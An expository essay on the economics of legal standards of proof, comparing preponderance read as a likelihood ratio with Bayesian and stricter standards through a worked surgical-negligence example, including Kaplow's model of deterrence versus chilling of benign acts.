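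The argument depends on a limit to damages. If courts could award $200,000 for signals 3 and 4, deterrence of 0.50 would be enough to make every surgeon with c below $100,000 take care. Demougin and Fluet point out that their rule achieves this with the smallest possible award, and they worry that large awards make it expensive to become a physician. But careful surgeons would pay less on average if the award were larger and limited to signal 4. They expect to pay $40,000 each under the $200,000 rule, but would expect to pay only about $14,000 if a court awarded about $286,000 for signal 4 alone, which would create the same incentive. So the case for preponderance is strongest when the law limits damages to the loss, or when defendants could not pay more.

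### When the accident itself is evidence

In that version of the model, careful surgeons do no harm. More realistically, accidents happen to careful people too, only less often. Demougin and Fluet (2004), in *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, assume that an accident has probability p_l under low care and p_h under high care, and that the injured person can sue only after an accident. They also assume that the harm is larger than the injurer's wealth. Deterrence is greatest if the injurer pays whenever

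p_l × f_l(x) > p_h × f_h(x)

where f_l(x) and f_h(x) are the likelihoods of the other evidence, given that an accident has happened. The court counts the accident as one more piece of evidence against the injurer.

This can reverse the outcome for weak evidence. Suppose an accident follows 30 percent of careless operations and 10 percent of careful ones, and the four signals have the same probabilities as before. The brief delay favours the surgeon by three to two, but the accident favours the patient by three to one. Together they favour the patient by two to one, so the surgeon should now pay damages after signals 2, 3 and 4. Deterrence is 0.30 × 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.22. If the surgeon can pay at most $100,000, this induces care that costs up to $22,000, compared with $19,000 if only signals 3 and 4 lead to liability.

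The law could instead make surgeons pay after every accident, however careful they were, a rule known as strict liability. Deterrence would be 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, slightly weaker than under the best negligence rule. Demougin and Fluet prove that a negligence rule can deter better than strict liability only if some possible evidence would make high care the more likely explanation even after an accident. In the example, a clean log does this. If careless operations led to accidents six times as often as careful ones, even a clean log would not be enough, and strict liability would deter best.

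### Why the court must ignore base rates

Suppose 90 percent of surgeons have a cost of care below $50,000. With liability for signals 3 and 4, 90 percent of surgeons take care. A judge who knows this, and who reads preponderance as a posterior probability above 50 percent, would apply Bayes' rule:

- At signal 3, the probability of low care is (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.15), or 18 percent.
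- At signal 4, it is (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 47 percent.

Neither probability is above 50 percent, so this judge would never find a surgeon liable, even when a nurse saw the mistake, and liability would give surgeons no incentive to take care.

Surgeons would notice, and fewer of them would take care. As carelessness spread, the judge would again find the nurse's testimony convincing. Suppose taking care costs less than $35,000 for 75 percent of surgeons. There could then be a stable outcome in which those surgeons take care and courts find liability only for signal 4. The posterior probability that a surgeon was careless would be 73 percent for signal 4 and 40 percent for signal 3, so judges would have no reason to change their rulings.

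In 100 operations, these judges would make about 19 mistakes, counting the patients who never sue because they would lose. Judges who ignored the base rate and also found liability for signal 3 would make 21, but there would be only 10 careless operations instead of 25. If the purpose of liability is to prevent harm, avoiding 15 careless operations is surely worth two extra mistakes, unless mistaken verdicts are very bad in themselves. This version of the model leaves out that possibility.

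The judge rules too late to affect the operation. Fluet compares this problem to time inconsistency in macroeconomics, where a government announces a good policy and later does better by abandoning it. He notes that the same problem arises with contracts. Both parties to a contract can gain at signing if the court will later judge a suspected breach by the likelihoods alone, because performance becomes more reliable and the contract more valuable. The advantage over a court that seeks the truth is larger when the evidence is poor.

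Henrik Lando of Copenhagen Business School reached the same theorem independently. In *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, Lando (2002) shows that the likelihood ratio need not indicate what a particular person did. He uses the textbook model of an employer who cannot observe a worker's effort but can work out from the pay scheme exactly how hard the worker will try. It still makes sense for the employer to cut pay after bad results, because otherwise the worker would stop trying. The employer therefore punishes results that are typical of low effort while knowing that effort was high.

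### Exclusionary rules

Common-law courts exclude much of the evidence that would tell a judge how likely a given defendant was to be careless. This includes evidence that the defendant did something similar on another occasion, has a reputation for carelessness, or is a type of person who tends to act in a certain way. A court that wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible would use all of it. Demougin and Fluet therefore argue that deterrence explains the common law of evidence better than error minimisation does.

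Demougin and Fluet ask what a court should do if studies showed that female physicians are more careful than male ones. Suppose 10 percent of women and 40 percent of men operate carelessly, and the four signals apply to both. A judge who used these base rates would find men liable for signals 3 and 4 and would never find women liable. Men would face deterrence of 0.50 and women none. If a third group were careless 90 percent of the time, the judge would find its members liable even when the log was clean, so they would have no reason to improve. At both extremes, using base rates removes the incentive to take care because the verdict no longer depends on what the surgeon did. Fluet concludes that incentives alone, apart from fairness, can justify refusing to judge people by such statistics.

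Lando extends this argument with an example of two subcultures. In one, hardly anyone would consider theft, and in the other, nearly everyone steals when they stand to gain. The police catch one person from each, with identical evidence against both. Lando argues that if only deterrence matters and the penalty is a fine, the court should reach the same verdict in both cases. To deter the few potential thieves in the honest group, the court may have to fine someone who is probably innocent. Many people will find this conclusion hard to accept, and it depends heavily on treating a fine as a mere transfer of money.

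The theorem also resolves a well-known puzzle about bare statistics. Of 1,000 people at a rock concert, 600 got in without paying, and nobody kept the ticket stubs. The organiser sues one person chosen at random, who has a 60 percent chance of being a gatecrasher. Most lawyers feel that the organiser should lose, although the claim is more likely true than not. Demougin and Fluet agree, because the 60 percent is a base rate. Evidence that someone was in the audience is equally likely whether or not they paid. If that evidence were enough for liability, ticket buyers would face the same risk as gatecrashers, so nobody would have a reason to buy a ticket.

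Fluet applies the same reasoning to a version of the bus case in which one company runs 55 percent of the trips in town. He treats that figure as irrelevant because it was true before the accident and does not depend on which company caused it. This is less convincing than in the gatecrasher case, because the number of bus accidents depends on how the companies drive, while the gatecrasher's presence at the concert is not evidence of whether they paid. If the larger company had to pay for every accident in which nobody could identify the bus, each accident its own drivers avoided would save it the full damages. It would have a strong incentive to take care, though its smaller rival would have none. If courts never award damages in these cases, the cases give neither company any incentive.

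### Whether this is the preponderance standard

Kaplow objects that the rule in the theorem is not preponderance as lawyers understand it. The legal question is whether this defendant more likely than not did wrong, and the answer depends on the base rate. He accepts the mathematics. In his notation, deterrence is greatest when p_B′ = 1, where p_B′ is the rise in the probability that an innocent person pays for each one-point rise in the probability that a wrongdoer pays. A court should keep relaxing its evidence threshold until the two probabilities rise at the same rate. Under preponderance read as a posterior, the corresponding condition is

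share who do wrong = p_B′ × share who do not

The two conditions agree only if exactly half of people do wrong. If 90 percent are careful, the posterior rule stops relaxing the threshold when p_B′ is one-ninth, which is much too early for deterrence.

Kaplow says that Demougin and Fluet and Lando give the impression that the two rules are the same. That is a little unfair. Lando says that preponderance, as he defines it, has nothing to do with a probability of guilt above 50 percent, and he criticises other scholars for mixing the two up. Demougin and Fluet show in their own model that a judge who uses the true base rate will almost never reach the best rule. They require the judge to approach each case with equal "normative" priors, treating high and low care as equally likely whatever the true base rate is. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the posterior probability of low care is above 50 percent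 exactly when p_low(x) is greater than p_high(x).

They borrow this idea from Posner, who wrote in 1999 that the person deciding the facts should begin with even odds. In the cab problem, courts that start from even odds make more mistakes, as Cheng pointed out, but on the deterrence view they should start there anyway.

So the disagreement is about what the law means by preponderance. Fluet argues from the history of the word "probability". The French Academy's dictionary defined it in 1694 as likelihood or the appearance of truth, and added the mathematical sense only in 1762. Lawyers still used the word in the older sense in the early nineteenth century, when the common-law standard was taking its final form. The Bayesian reading became dominant among legal scholars only from the 1970s. Fluet therefore thinks preponderance can just as well mean that the evidence supports one side more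 than the other.

This shows that the Bayesian reading is recent, but it doesn't show that judges originally had likelihood ratios in mind. A juror in 1850 might well have thought that a claim against a surgeon lacked the appearance of truth because surgeons are rarely careless. The wording that jurors hear today doesn't settle which reading is right either, since Pennsylvania's model instruction contains both.

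Kaplow seems to be right about the ordinary meaning of "more likely than not", but Demougin and Fluet better explain why courts combine that standard with a ban on character evidence. Their proof of efficiency applies only to the combination, and it is not clear that courts achieve it. Exclusionary rules stop lawyers from presenting base rates, but they cannot remove what jurors already believe. A juror who thinks that nearly all surgeons are careful will need strong evidence to find a particular surgeon careless, even if no one mentions a statistic at trial.

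### When the parties hold the evidence

So far we have assumed that the court sees all the evidence. In practice the parties have the evidence and can withhold whatever hurts their case. This would not matter if everyone knew that both sides had all of it, because whichever side a document helped would produce it. But if a party may not have a document, the court can't tell whether a party that stays silent is hiding the document or doesn't have it.

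Demougin and Fluet divide the evidence into a part y that both sides always have and a part z that each side may or may not have. Nobody can fabricate evidence, but either side can withhold z. Deterrence is still greatest under a more-likely-than-not rule. If someone produces z, the court compares p_low(y, z) with p_high(y, z) as before. If nobody does, the surgeon should pay when

p_low(y) × Q_low(y) > p_high(y) × Q_high(y)

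where Q is the probability that z stays hidden, assuming that each side would produce it if it helped. Silence thus becomes a piece of evidence, and its meaning depends on who was likely to have the missing document.

In the surgical example, let y be the nurse's statement and z the monitor log. If the nurse noticed nothing, the log would show whether the signal is 1 or 3. Suppose the surgeon has a usable copy 90 percent of the time and the patient 10 percent. The statement by itself favours the surgeon, because the probability that the nurse notices nothing is 0.65 after high care and 0.40 after low care. But if the log were clean, the surgeon would usually produce it. The probability that the nurse notices nothing and neither side produces the log is 0.185 after high care and 0.28 after low care, so in that case the surgeon should pay.

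This puts the burden of production on the surgeon, and deterrence is 0.46, close to the 0.50 that a fully informed court could achieve. If the patient had to produce the log instead, deterrence would be about 0.37. This supports the intuition that the side with better access to the evidence should have to produce it. But access is not the only factor. If the surgeon and the patient each had the log 90 percent of the time, putting the burden on the patient would be slightly better, because the nurse's statement itself favours the surgeon.

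Courts that simply apply preponderance with even prior odds might not arrive at the best rule. Suppose everyone expects the court to rule for the patient when no log appears. Patients then sue on the nurse's statement alone, and surgeons with clean logs produce them. The surgeons who stay silent have mostly been careless, since this outcome has probability 0.31 after low care and 0.20 after high care. Under preponderance, the court therefore rules for the patient when no log appears, as everyone expected.

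Suppose instead that everyone expects the court to rule for the surgeon when no log appears. Patients without the log do not sue. If one did, the surgeon would expect to win and so would not pay to produce even a clean log. The court would therefore learn nothing from the log's absence, and would take the nurse's statement at face value and rule for the surgeon. These expectations also come true, but deterrence is only 0.37 instead of 0.46. Each situation is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by being the only one to act differently. Demougin and Fluet prove that whenever the missing part of the evidence could decide the case for either side, both equilibria exist if the two sides are likely enough to have that part. The equilibrium with weaker deterrence can also be the one in which courts find liability too readily.

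A statute or a higher court can solve this by announcing who must produce the log. In this model, the burden of production works as a coordination device. Once everyone knows that a silent surgeon will lose, patients sue, surgeons disclose, and the court's inference from silence is correct. Fluet describes a similar French statute of 2002, under which a hospital must prove that an infection a patient caught there had an outside cause. But such rules apply to whole classes of cases, and the best assignment of the burden may differ from one case to the next.

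Demougin and Fluet therefore also consider a judge who can intervene during the trial. After hearing the nurse, while the parties can still respond, the judge announces who will win if nobody produces more evidence. A judge who starts from even odds and wants to avoid mistakes will ask for the log from the side whose silence would be more revealing. When the announcement is binding, only the best equilibrium remains. The result also holds for non-binding announcements, as long as the parties believe them whenever the judge would have no reason to mislead them or to decide differently later. German judges can give this kind of warning, and the court records it. American federal judges have the power to question witnesses but rarely use it.

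### Lando's conditions

Lando treats the theorem as a benchmark and lists four conditions under which maximum deterrence is also best for society: only efficiency matters, people are risk-neutral, sanctions cost society nothing, and a person can face a suit without having broken the law. He also assumes, for simplicity, that everyone sees the same evidence. Both sides can then predict the verdict, so they settle without paying for a trial.

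The theorem assumes that only efficiency matters, which excludes any concern for fairness, including an objection in principle to punishing the innocent. Even if only efficiency matters, the more-likely-than-not standard may not be efficient when liability discourages useful activity, such as operating on difficult patients. This is Kaplow's main argument against using the theorem to guide policy.

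Risk aversion does not change which rule deters most, but it makes the risk of liability a burden to weigh against deterrence. Suppose a piece of evidence turns up after 11 percent of careless operations and 10 percent of careful ones. Treating it as grounds for liability raises deterrence by only 0.01, yet exposes one careful surgeon in ten to a bill of $100,000. If surgeons dislike risk, the extra deterrence does not justify the risk they bear, and the court should require somewhat stronger evidence.

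The same reasoning applies when sanctions are expensive to impose, as prison is, or when trials are expensive. Demougin and Fluet agree that the cost of presenting evidence seems to justify a stricter standard, because fewer patients would then sue. But *Preponderance of the Evidence* (Demougin and Fluet, 2000) had found that preponderance is the only efficient standard under a negligence rule when information about the defendant's behaviour is costly to produce. The effect of costs therefore depends on how the model includes them.

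Lando considers whether very high fines could deter too much, and whether courts should then raise the standard of proof. He thinks it would be better to monitor people less, since monitoring is expensive and the standard of proof, on his assumptions, costs nothing. Deffains and Fluet (2012) find, however, that if injurers are concerned about their reputation as well as damages, a standard stricter than preponderance makes the most people take care.

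Lando thinks other scholars have overlooked the theorem's condition that a person can face a suit without having broken the law. The theorem balances the risk that careful people will have to pay damages against the risk that careless people will. But if someone decides against committing a murder, there is no murder for them to be wrongly convicted of. Their risk of being convicted of someone else's crime is much the same whether or not they commit one themselves. Mistaken convictions therefore do little to weaken the incentive to obey the law, and if deterrence were all that mattered, courts should convict on almost any evidence. The case for a demanding standard for crimes like murder has to rest on something other than deterrence. The theorem does apply to speeding, breach of contract, and accidents that can happen even when people are careful, such as nerve damage during surgery.

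## When courts should ask for more than a preponderance

Deterrence is greatest under the more-likely-than-not rule, but a slightly stricter standard reduces it very little. The stricter standard is therefore worth adopting if it has some other benefit, such as fewer careful surgeons being wrongly blamed. Most arguments for requiring more than a preponderance have this form and differ in which benefit they are based on.

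### When mistakes matter in themselves

Demougin and Fluet extend their accident model by treating mistaken verdicts as bad in themselves. Society now wants to minimise

cost of care + accident losses + λ × probability of a mistaken verdict

where λ is the weight on mistakes, and both kinds of mistake count equally. If λ is zero, the court should maximise deterrence as before. If λ is positive, it should accept a little less deterrence in return for fewer mistakes, and it can reach any level somewhat below the maximum in two ways.

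In the surgical example, the greatest possible deterrence is 0.50. Suppose the court settles for 0.40. It could follow a loose rule and hold surgeons liable unless the nurse noticed nothing and the log is clean. Or it could follow a strict rule and hold them liable when the nurse saw a mistake, plus a third of the time when the log shows an ignored alarm. (The third has to be random here because there are only four kinds of evidence. With finer evidence, the court could simply draw a line.)

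| Rule | Careful surgeons who pay | Careless surgeons who escape | Mistakes in 100 operations, 80 careful | Mistakes in 100 operations, 20 careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 50% | 18 | 42 |
| Loose | 50% | 10% | 42 | 18 |

The loose rule makes both careful and careless surgeons 40 percentage points more likely to pay, so deterrence stays the same. But it leads to more mistaken verdicts against careful surgeons and fewer mistaken verdicts in favor of careless ones. If G is the share of people who take care and the loose rule raises everyone's probability of paying by d, the probability of a mistaken verdict changes by d × (2G − 1), which is an increase whenever more than half of people are careful.

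The burden of persuasion should fall on the side whose claim is less likely to begin with. If most people are careful, the injured person should have to prove carelessness with evidence that is more than k times as probable under low care as under high care, where k is above 1. If most people are careless, the injurer should have to prove care, again with k above 1.

The best k falls as the potential loss grows, because preventing accidents becomes more valuable relative to avoiding mistakes. This result depends on damages staying fixed while the loss grows, as they do when the injurer cannot pay more.

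How far above 1 should k be? Deffains and Fluet (2007), in *Legal versus Normative Incentives under Judicial Error*, give a formula for a similar model. Let y be the share of people who behave properly and w the weight on mistakes relative to deterrence. Leaving reputation aside, the court should find liability when the likelihood ratio exceeds

(1 + w × y) / (1 + w × (1 − y))

If 90 percent of people behave properly, this threshold is 1 when w is zero and 5 when w is 10, and it approaches 9 as w grows without limit. At a ratio of 9, the posterior probability of carelessness is 50 percent, but at a ratio of 5 it is only 36 percent. The standard is therefore higher only in the strength of evidence it requires, and a judge who applied it knowing the base rate would still hold some people liable who had probably done nothing wrong.

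### An explanation of continental law

Demougin and Fluet use their model to explain the stricter continental standard. Clermont and Sherwin had suggested that the high standard makes verdicts look legitimate by leading the public to believe that judges never act on doubtful facts. They also noticed that continental judges seem to apply the standard "haphazardly" and shift the burden of proof more readily.

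All three features could follow from a concern about mistakes. The best k is above 1 and depends on the size of the loss, how many people find care expensive and how much care reduces accidents. A court that chose the best k every time would look inconsistent to anyone trying to infer a single standard from its decisions. It would also move the burden to whichever side had the less likely story. On this reading, the common law pursues deterrence through one simple rule and a ban on base rates, while continental law gives more weight to the truth. Demougin and Fluet don't claim to have the final word.

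Continental practice fits this only loosely. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019), in *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation*, list causation in medical malpractice and the theft of an insured item among the facts that need only be more probable than not in German and Swiss courts. But the courts accept this lower standard because such facts are hard to prove, which isn't one of the factors that lower k in the model.

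A bigger problem is that the formula above never requires a probability over 50 percent when both mistakes count equally, however heavily they are weighted. A judge who must be convinced surely needs more than that, so to explain the continental standard, we have to assume that courts dislike mistaken liability more than mistaken exoneration. The gap to explain may also be smaller than the codes suggest, since the Swiss court members in Schweizer's experiment granted claims at a probability of about 63 percent.

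### Stigma

A surgeon whom a court finds negligent loses respect as well as money. In the model of Deffains and Fluet (2012), in *The Role of Social Interactions in the Design of Legal Regimes*, some people always take care because they mind harming others. The rest would merely like to be thought conscientious. The public learns whom the courts have held liable, but not what the evidence was. If every victim can sue, someone in the second group takes care when

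cost of care ≤ deterrence × (damages + value of the lost reputation)

How much reputation a surgeon loses when found negligent depends on how strongly the finding suggests that the surgeon isn't conscientious. Suppose half of all surgeons are conscientious and 60 percent of the others take care too. If courts find liability for either an ignored alarm or a mistake the nurse saw, 33 percent of the surgeons held liable are conscientious, compared with 57 percent of those not held liable, a gap of 24 points. If courts find liability only for a mistake the nurse saw, the gap grows to 33 points, because a finding of negligence is then stronger evidence against the surgeon.

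The stricter rule also cuts deterrence from 0.50 to 0.35, and in this example that loss outweighs the extra stigma however much surgeons value their reputations. But when evidence comes in fine gradations, a slight tightening barely reduces deterrence and still adds stigma, so the standard that makes the most people take care is always somewhat stricter than preponderance.

This assumes that courts find fewer than half of people negligent. If they found more than half negligent, escaping liability would be more informative than being found liable, and the injurer should have to prove care to a demanding standard. Accidents and lawsuits are usually rare, so the plaintiff should usually keep the burden of proof.

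In their 2007 paper, Deffains and Fluet also let courts respond to stigma. If people begin to care less about what their neighbours think, a mistaken finding of negligence does less harm to an innocent defendant, so courts accept weaker evidence. Findings based on weaker evidence carry less stigma, which leads courts to relax the standard further. A small social difference could therefore leave one country with high stigma and a high standard and another with low stigma and a low standard, even though about as many people take care in both. Deffains and Fluet think this might explain the difference between continental and common law, and why continental courts have been relaxing their requirements in accident cases. However, models with self-reinforcing effects can produce many patterns, and nobody has shown that stigma differs between these countries in the way the theory requires.

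### Costly and unjust punishment

Damages mostly move money from one person to another, while prison is expensive for taxpayers and even worse for prisoners. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, show that the burden of imprisonment is enough to justify a standard stricter than the one that deters best, even if convicting an innocent person is no worse morally than acquitting a guilty one. A stricter standard means fewer punishments of both guilty and innocent people. Raising the standard slightly above the one that deters best reduces deterrence by almost nothing and saves the expense of those punishments.

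The best standard depends on the cost of punishment relative to the harm from the crime. When punishment costs little or the crime is very harmful, the best standard is close to the one that deters best. Rizzolli and Saraceno think this is why officials can impose administrative penalties on weaker evidence than a criminal court would need.

Their model fits offences that the police detect by checking everyone, such as speeding, where innocent and guilty people are equally likely to come before the court. It fits murder less well because, Lando argues, mistaken convictions for murder barely affect deterrence. If so, every increase in the standard, including the first, weakens deterrence.

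Mungan (2011) argues in *A Utilitarian Justification for Heightened Standards of Proof in Criminal Trials* that innocent people may also take precautions to avoid a false conviction, and that under some conditions the burden of these precautions alone justifies a higher criminal standard.

Lando (2003), in *Prevention of Crime and the Optimal Standard of Proof in Criminal Law*, tried to put numbers on the trade-off for sexual violence against women. In simplified notation, the lowest probability of guilt that should lead to conviction is

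(W + c) / [(W + c) + (A − c) + B]

W is the injustice of a wrongful conviction, A the injustice of a wrongful acquittal, c the cost of carrying out the punishment, and B the value of preventing crimes through stricter enforcement. To estimate the moral weights, Lando surveyed 49 students and faculty at Copenhagen Business School. The median respondent would let 10 guilty people go free, or accept 5 more crimes, to avoid one wrongful conviction.

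With A set at 1, these answers imply that W is 10 and the harm of the crime itself is 2. Lando put c at about one-sixth and B at 4.2. The best standard is then 67 percent, but it would be 92 percent without the preventive effect. A rough calculation for the United States gave 82 percent.

Even after counting prevention, Lando's standard for this crime is well above 50 percent, but the figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that increasing expected punishment by 10 percent reduces the crime by about 1 percent. Lando mentions that other researchers call 1.5 percent the consensus estimate, which would lower the standard to about 59 percent. The moral weights affect the standard even more. About a third of the answers to the first survey question could be read as rejecting any such trade-off. In American surveys of more than 10,000 people by Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell,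 which Criminal Legal News describes, respondents rated the two mistakes as equally serious. If W were 1 and nothing else changed, the formula would give about 19 percent, far below the 50 percent at which Lando's model starts.

Lando (2004), in *The Size of the Sanction*, argues that instead of raising the standard of proof, courts should punish more heavily when the evidence is stronger, which can deter equally well with less punishment overall.

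Legal fees aren't a clear reason for a stricter standard either. In the model of Guerra and colleagues, the parties spend most when they are evenly matched. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and spending has constant returns. For a fairly good claim (a merit score of 1), each side spends $25,000 under preponderance and about $6,000 under clear and convincing evidence. For a very strong claim (a score of 3), each side spends less than $2,000 under preponderance but $25,000 under the higher standard, which turns an easy case into a close one.

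### Experiments on mistakes and compliance

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely measure how mistaken verdicts affect behaviour, because nobody knows which verdicts are mistaken. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, ran a theft game with 192 students in Milan. In the basic version, a player with 10 euros could steal 10 more from a stranger. The fine was also 10 euros, so theft gained nothing if every thief was fined and no honest player was. Under those conditions, 29 percent still stole.

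The first study put the same 48 students through several error rates:

| Honest players fined | Thieves who escape the fine | Players who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29% |
| 0% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 0% | 87% |
| 25% | 25% | 77% |

In each of the last three rows, the two error rates add up to 50 percent. If players cared only about average winnings, theft should be equally common in all three, and it nearly was. This supports the idea behind the theorem, that deterrence depends on the sum of the two error rates.

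The second study gave each of 144 new students a single decision. This time 75 percent stole when half the thieves escaped, and 92 percent stole when half the honest players were fined. Mistaken punishment led to more theft, apparently because players disliked risk. The fine took all of an honest player's 10 euros but only half of a thief's 20. When Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting amounts to even out this effect, the difference disappeared.

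The result qualifies Lando's claim that risk aversion leaves the best-deterring rule unchanged. That claim holds if paying hurts equally whether or not someone broke the rule, but if breaking the rule makes people much richer, a somewhat stricter standard deters better. The effect should be small for malpractice, because a surgeon who saves a little time by skimping is not much richer. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014) use behavioural economics in *In dubio pro reo* to argue more broadly that several features of human psychology make wrongful convictions worse for deterrence than wrongful acquittals.

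These were students playing for small sums, and the error rates they faced jumped from zero to 25 or 50 percent. A court that tightens its standard makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common, but usually by much less than that. A more recent experiment by Ottone, Ponzano and colleagues (2022) studied people who judge others rather than people deciding whether to comply. Participants cared about both kinds of mistake and would pay for more evidence to eliminate them. They also balanced the two risks by adjusting the severity of the punishment as well as the verdict, which is close to what Lando recommends.

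### How far the standard should move

The theory predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Suppose courts that held surgeons liable for either an ignored alarm or a witnessed mistake now require a witnessed mistake. With the costs of care assumed earlier, the share of surgeons who take care falls from 90 to 75 percent. If the cost of care is spread evenly between $35,000 and $50,000 among the surgeons who stop taking care, the 15 extra careless operations in every 100 cause a net loss of about $860,000. The table shows how much each avoided event would have to be worth for the stricter rule to break even.

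| What the stricter rule reduces | Looser rule, per 100 operations | Stricter rule, per 100 operations | Break-even value of each one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of either kind | 21 | 18.75 | $383,000 |
| All findings of liability | 25 | 13.75 | $77,000 |
| Mistaken liability | 18 | 3.75 | $61,000 |

Disliking both mistakes equally is a weak reason for the stricter rule here, because it justifies the rule only if each mistake is nearly four times as bad as the $100,000 injury. The cost of sanctions is also a weak reason if the sanction is damages, but a strong one if it is prison. The best argument for a higher civil standard is that mistaken liability does special harm to the person held liable, for example by ending a careful surgeon's career. That would also explain why American courts require clear and convincing evidence to end a parent's rights but not to award overtime pay.

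The most robust conclusion is that the standard should rise when most people behave properly and liability has costs beyond the money that changes hands. This conclusion requires little more than that deterrence be nearly flat around its peak, so that raising the standard slightly from there barely weakens deterrence. But when there are only a few distinct kinds of evidence, deterrence has a sharp corner at its peak, and a small extra cost may not justify any change in the standard.

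The other conclusions depend more on specific conditions. Shifting the burden to the defendant makes sense only if carelessness is the norm or findings of negligence are very common, so a court would need to know which classes of case meet either condition. The stigma result holds only if the public hears about verdicts but not the evidence. If patients can read that a surgeon lost narrowly on a disputed log, a strict standard adds much less to the disgrace of losing.

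## Kaplow's case against any fixed threshold

A surgeon who fears being wrongly found negligent can turn the patient away, an option the models so far leave out. In Demougin and Fluet's model, surgeons always operate and choose only how much care to take, so mistaken liability does harm only by weakening the incentive to take care. Kaplow thinks it also discourages useful activities that look like wrongdoing. For example, physicians avoid high-risk patients, and a firm drops a promotional price because a court might take it for an attempt to ruin a rival. Honest companies also pay more to raise capital if buyers of new shares often win suits against them.

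Kaplow calls this effect "chilling" and reserves "deterrence" for the discouragement of harmful acts. Once chilling is taken into account, the best threshold depends on facts that vary from one kind of case to another, so no fixed probability or strength of evidence can be right for every kind.

### Two groups of people

In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) divides people into two groups. One group can commit a harmful act, which benefits them and harms others by an amount h. The other can perform a benign act, which looks similar and benefits them but harms nobody. In the surgical example, the first group might be surgeons who could rush an operation, and the second might be surgeons who could take on a difficult patient and operate carefully. Either operation can leave a worrying record.

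γ (gamma) is the number of opportunities to commit a benign act for every opportunity to commit a harmful one. Only benign acts that someone could mistake for harmful ones count. For a speeding law, these would be trips by drivers who stay just under the limit.

People know what kind of act is open to them and what they would gain from it, but the authorities don't. The authorities check some fraction of all acts, as police do when they patrol a road, and a court then looks at the evidence on each checked act. If the evidence is stronger than the threshold, the court imposes a fixed sanction. People who don't act face no sanction, so people act whenever their private benefit is greater than the expected sanction. The expected sanction is the chance of a check, times the chance that the court then finds liability, times the size of the sanction.

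A lower threshold raises the expected sanction for both groups, so it deters more harmful acts and chills more benign ones. Kaplow measures welfare as the total benefit of all the acts people commit minus the harm. Sanctions cancel out because they are payments from one person to another. He counts the wrongdoer's own benefit. For a polluter, this is usually the money saved by not installing cleaner equipment, which is a real cost to society if the firm does install it. Counting the wrongdoer's benefit may seem odd, though, for a crime like robbery.

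### Where the threshold should be

A court should keep lowering the threshold as long as the next small reduction does more good through deterrence than harm through chilling. At the best threshold, the two effects are equal:

rise in expected sanction for harmful acts × number of harmful acts at the margin × (harm − private benefit)

= rise in expected sanction for benign acts × number of benign acts at the margin × private benefit

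An act is "at the margin" if its private benefit is about equal to the expected sanction, so that a small change in the threshold decides whether it happens. Suppose a lower threshold raises the expected sanction for dumping waste in a river from 100 to 110. This changes the behaviour only of firms that save between 100 and 110 by dumping. Firms that save less already comply, and firms that save more will go on dumping, so the lower threshold reduces dumping by much only if many firms are in between.

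The value of stopping each harmful act depends on where the expected sanction starts. If the harm is 300, stopping a firm that saves 105 by dumping is worth 195. If the expected sanction were already 275, the next firms deterred would be saving about 280, and stopping each of them would be worth only 20. The loss from each chilled act grows as the expected sanction for benign acts rises. An increase from 2 to 4 chills acts worth about 3 each, while an increase from 60 to 62 chills acts worth about 61 each.

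In symbols, after cancelling the factors that appear on both sides, the condition is

f_H(b_H) × (h − b_H) = γ × p_B′ × f_B(b_B) × b_B

- b_H and b_B are the private benefits of the harmful and benign acts at the margin.
- f_H(b_H) and f_B(b_B) are the densities of people at those margins, meaning how many have benefits close to b_H and b_B.
- p_B′ is, as before, the rise in the probability that an innocent person pays for each one-point rise in the probability that a wrongdoer pays.

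More harm calls for a lower threshold, and more benign opportunities call for a higher one.

The corresponding condition for preponderance, read as a posterior probability of 50 percent, is

1 − F_H(b_H) = γ × p_B′ × [1 − F_B(b_B)]

Here F_H(b_H) is the share of the first group whose benefit is below b_H, so 1 − F_H(b_H) is the share who commit the harmful act. Similarly, 1 − F_B(b_B) is the share of the second group who perform the benign act.

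The two conditions share only γ and p_B′. The condition for the best threshold also includes the harm, the private benefits at the margin and the two densities, because the best threshold depends on how behaviour would change if the threshold moved. The preponderance condition instead includes the number of people who commit each kind of act, because a court that applies preponderance takes behaviour as given and decides which kind of act it is probably looking at. Kaplow shows that the probability of guilt in a case that just meets the best threshold can therefore be almost anything between zero and one.

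The deterrence-only theorem's condition, p_B′ = 1, is even simpler because both kinds of mistake affect the same surgeons, so the harm and the private benefits cancel out. They don't cancel out when mistaken liability deters a different group of people.

### The four signals again

Suppose the four kinds of evidence have the same probabilities as in the surgical example, but p_low now applies to harmful acts and p_high to benign ones. The authorities check every act and the sanction is 100 (in thousands of dollars), so the expected sanction is 100 times the chance of liability. Each harmful act causes harm of 100. Within each group, private benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

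If courts find liability only when a nurse saw a mistake (signal 4), the expected sanction is 40 for harmful acts and 5 for benign ones. This deters 40 percent of harmful acts. Their private benefit would have averaged 20, so society gains 80 from each act deterred, or 32 per harmful opportunity. The rule also chills 5 percent of benign acts. Their benefit would have averaged 2.5, so society loses 0.125 per benign opportunity. The net gain over no liability is 32 − 0.125γ. The table gives the same calculation for each rule.

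| Courts find liability on | Harmful acts deterred | Benign acts chilled | Gain per harmful opportunity | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 4 | 40% | 5% | 32 − 0.125γ | 32.0 | 31.9 | **30.8** |
| Signals 3 and 4 | 70% | 20% | 45.5 − 2γ | 45.3 | **43.5** | 25.5 |
| Signals 2 to 4 | 90% | 50% | 49.5 − 12.5γ | **48.3** | 37.0 | −75.5 |
| All signals | 100% | 100% | 50 − 50γ | 45.0 | 0 | −450 |

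If there is one benign opportunity for each harmful one, the best rule is to impose liability on signals 3 and 4, as Demougin and Fluet recommend. If there are ten benign opportunities for each harmful one, courts should impose liability only if a nurse saw a mistake. If there is one benign opportunity for every ten harmful ones, even a brief delay should be enough for liability. If there are more than 256 benign opportunities for each harmful one, the best policy is no liability.

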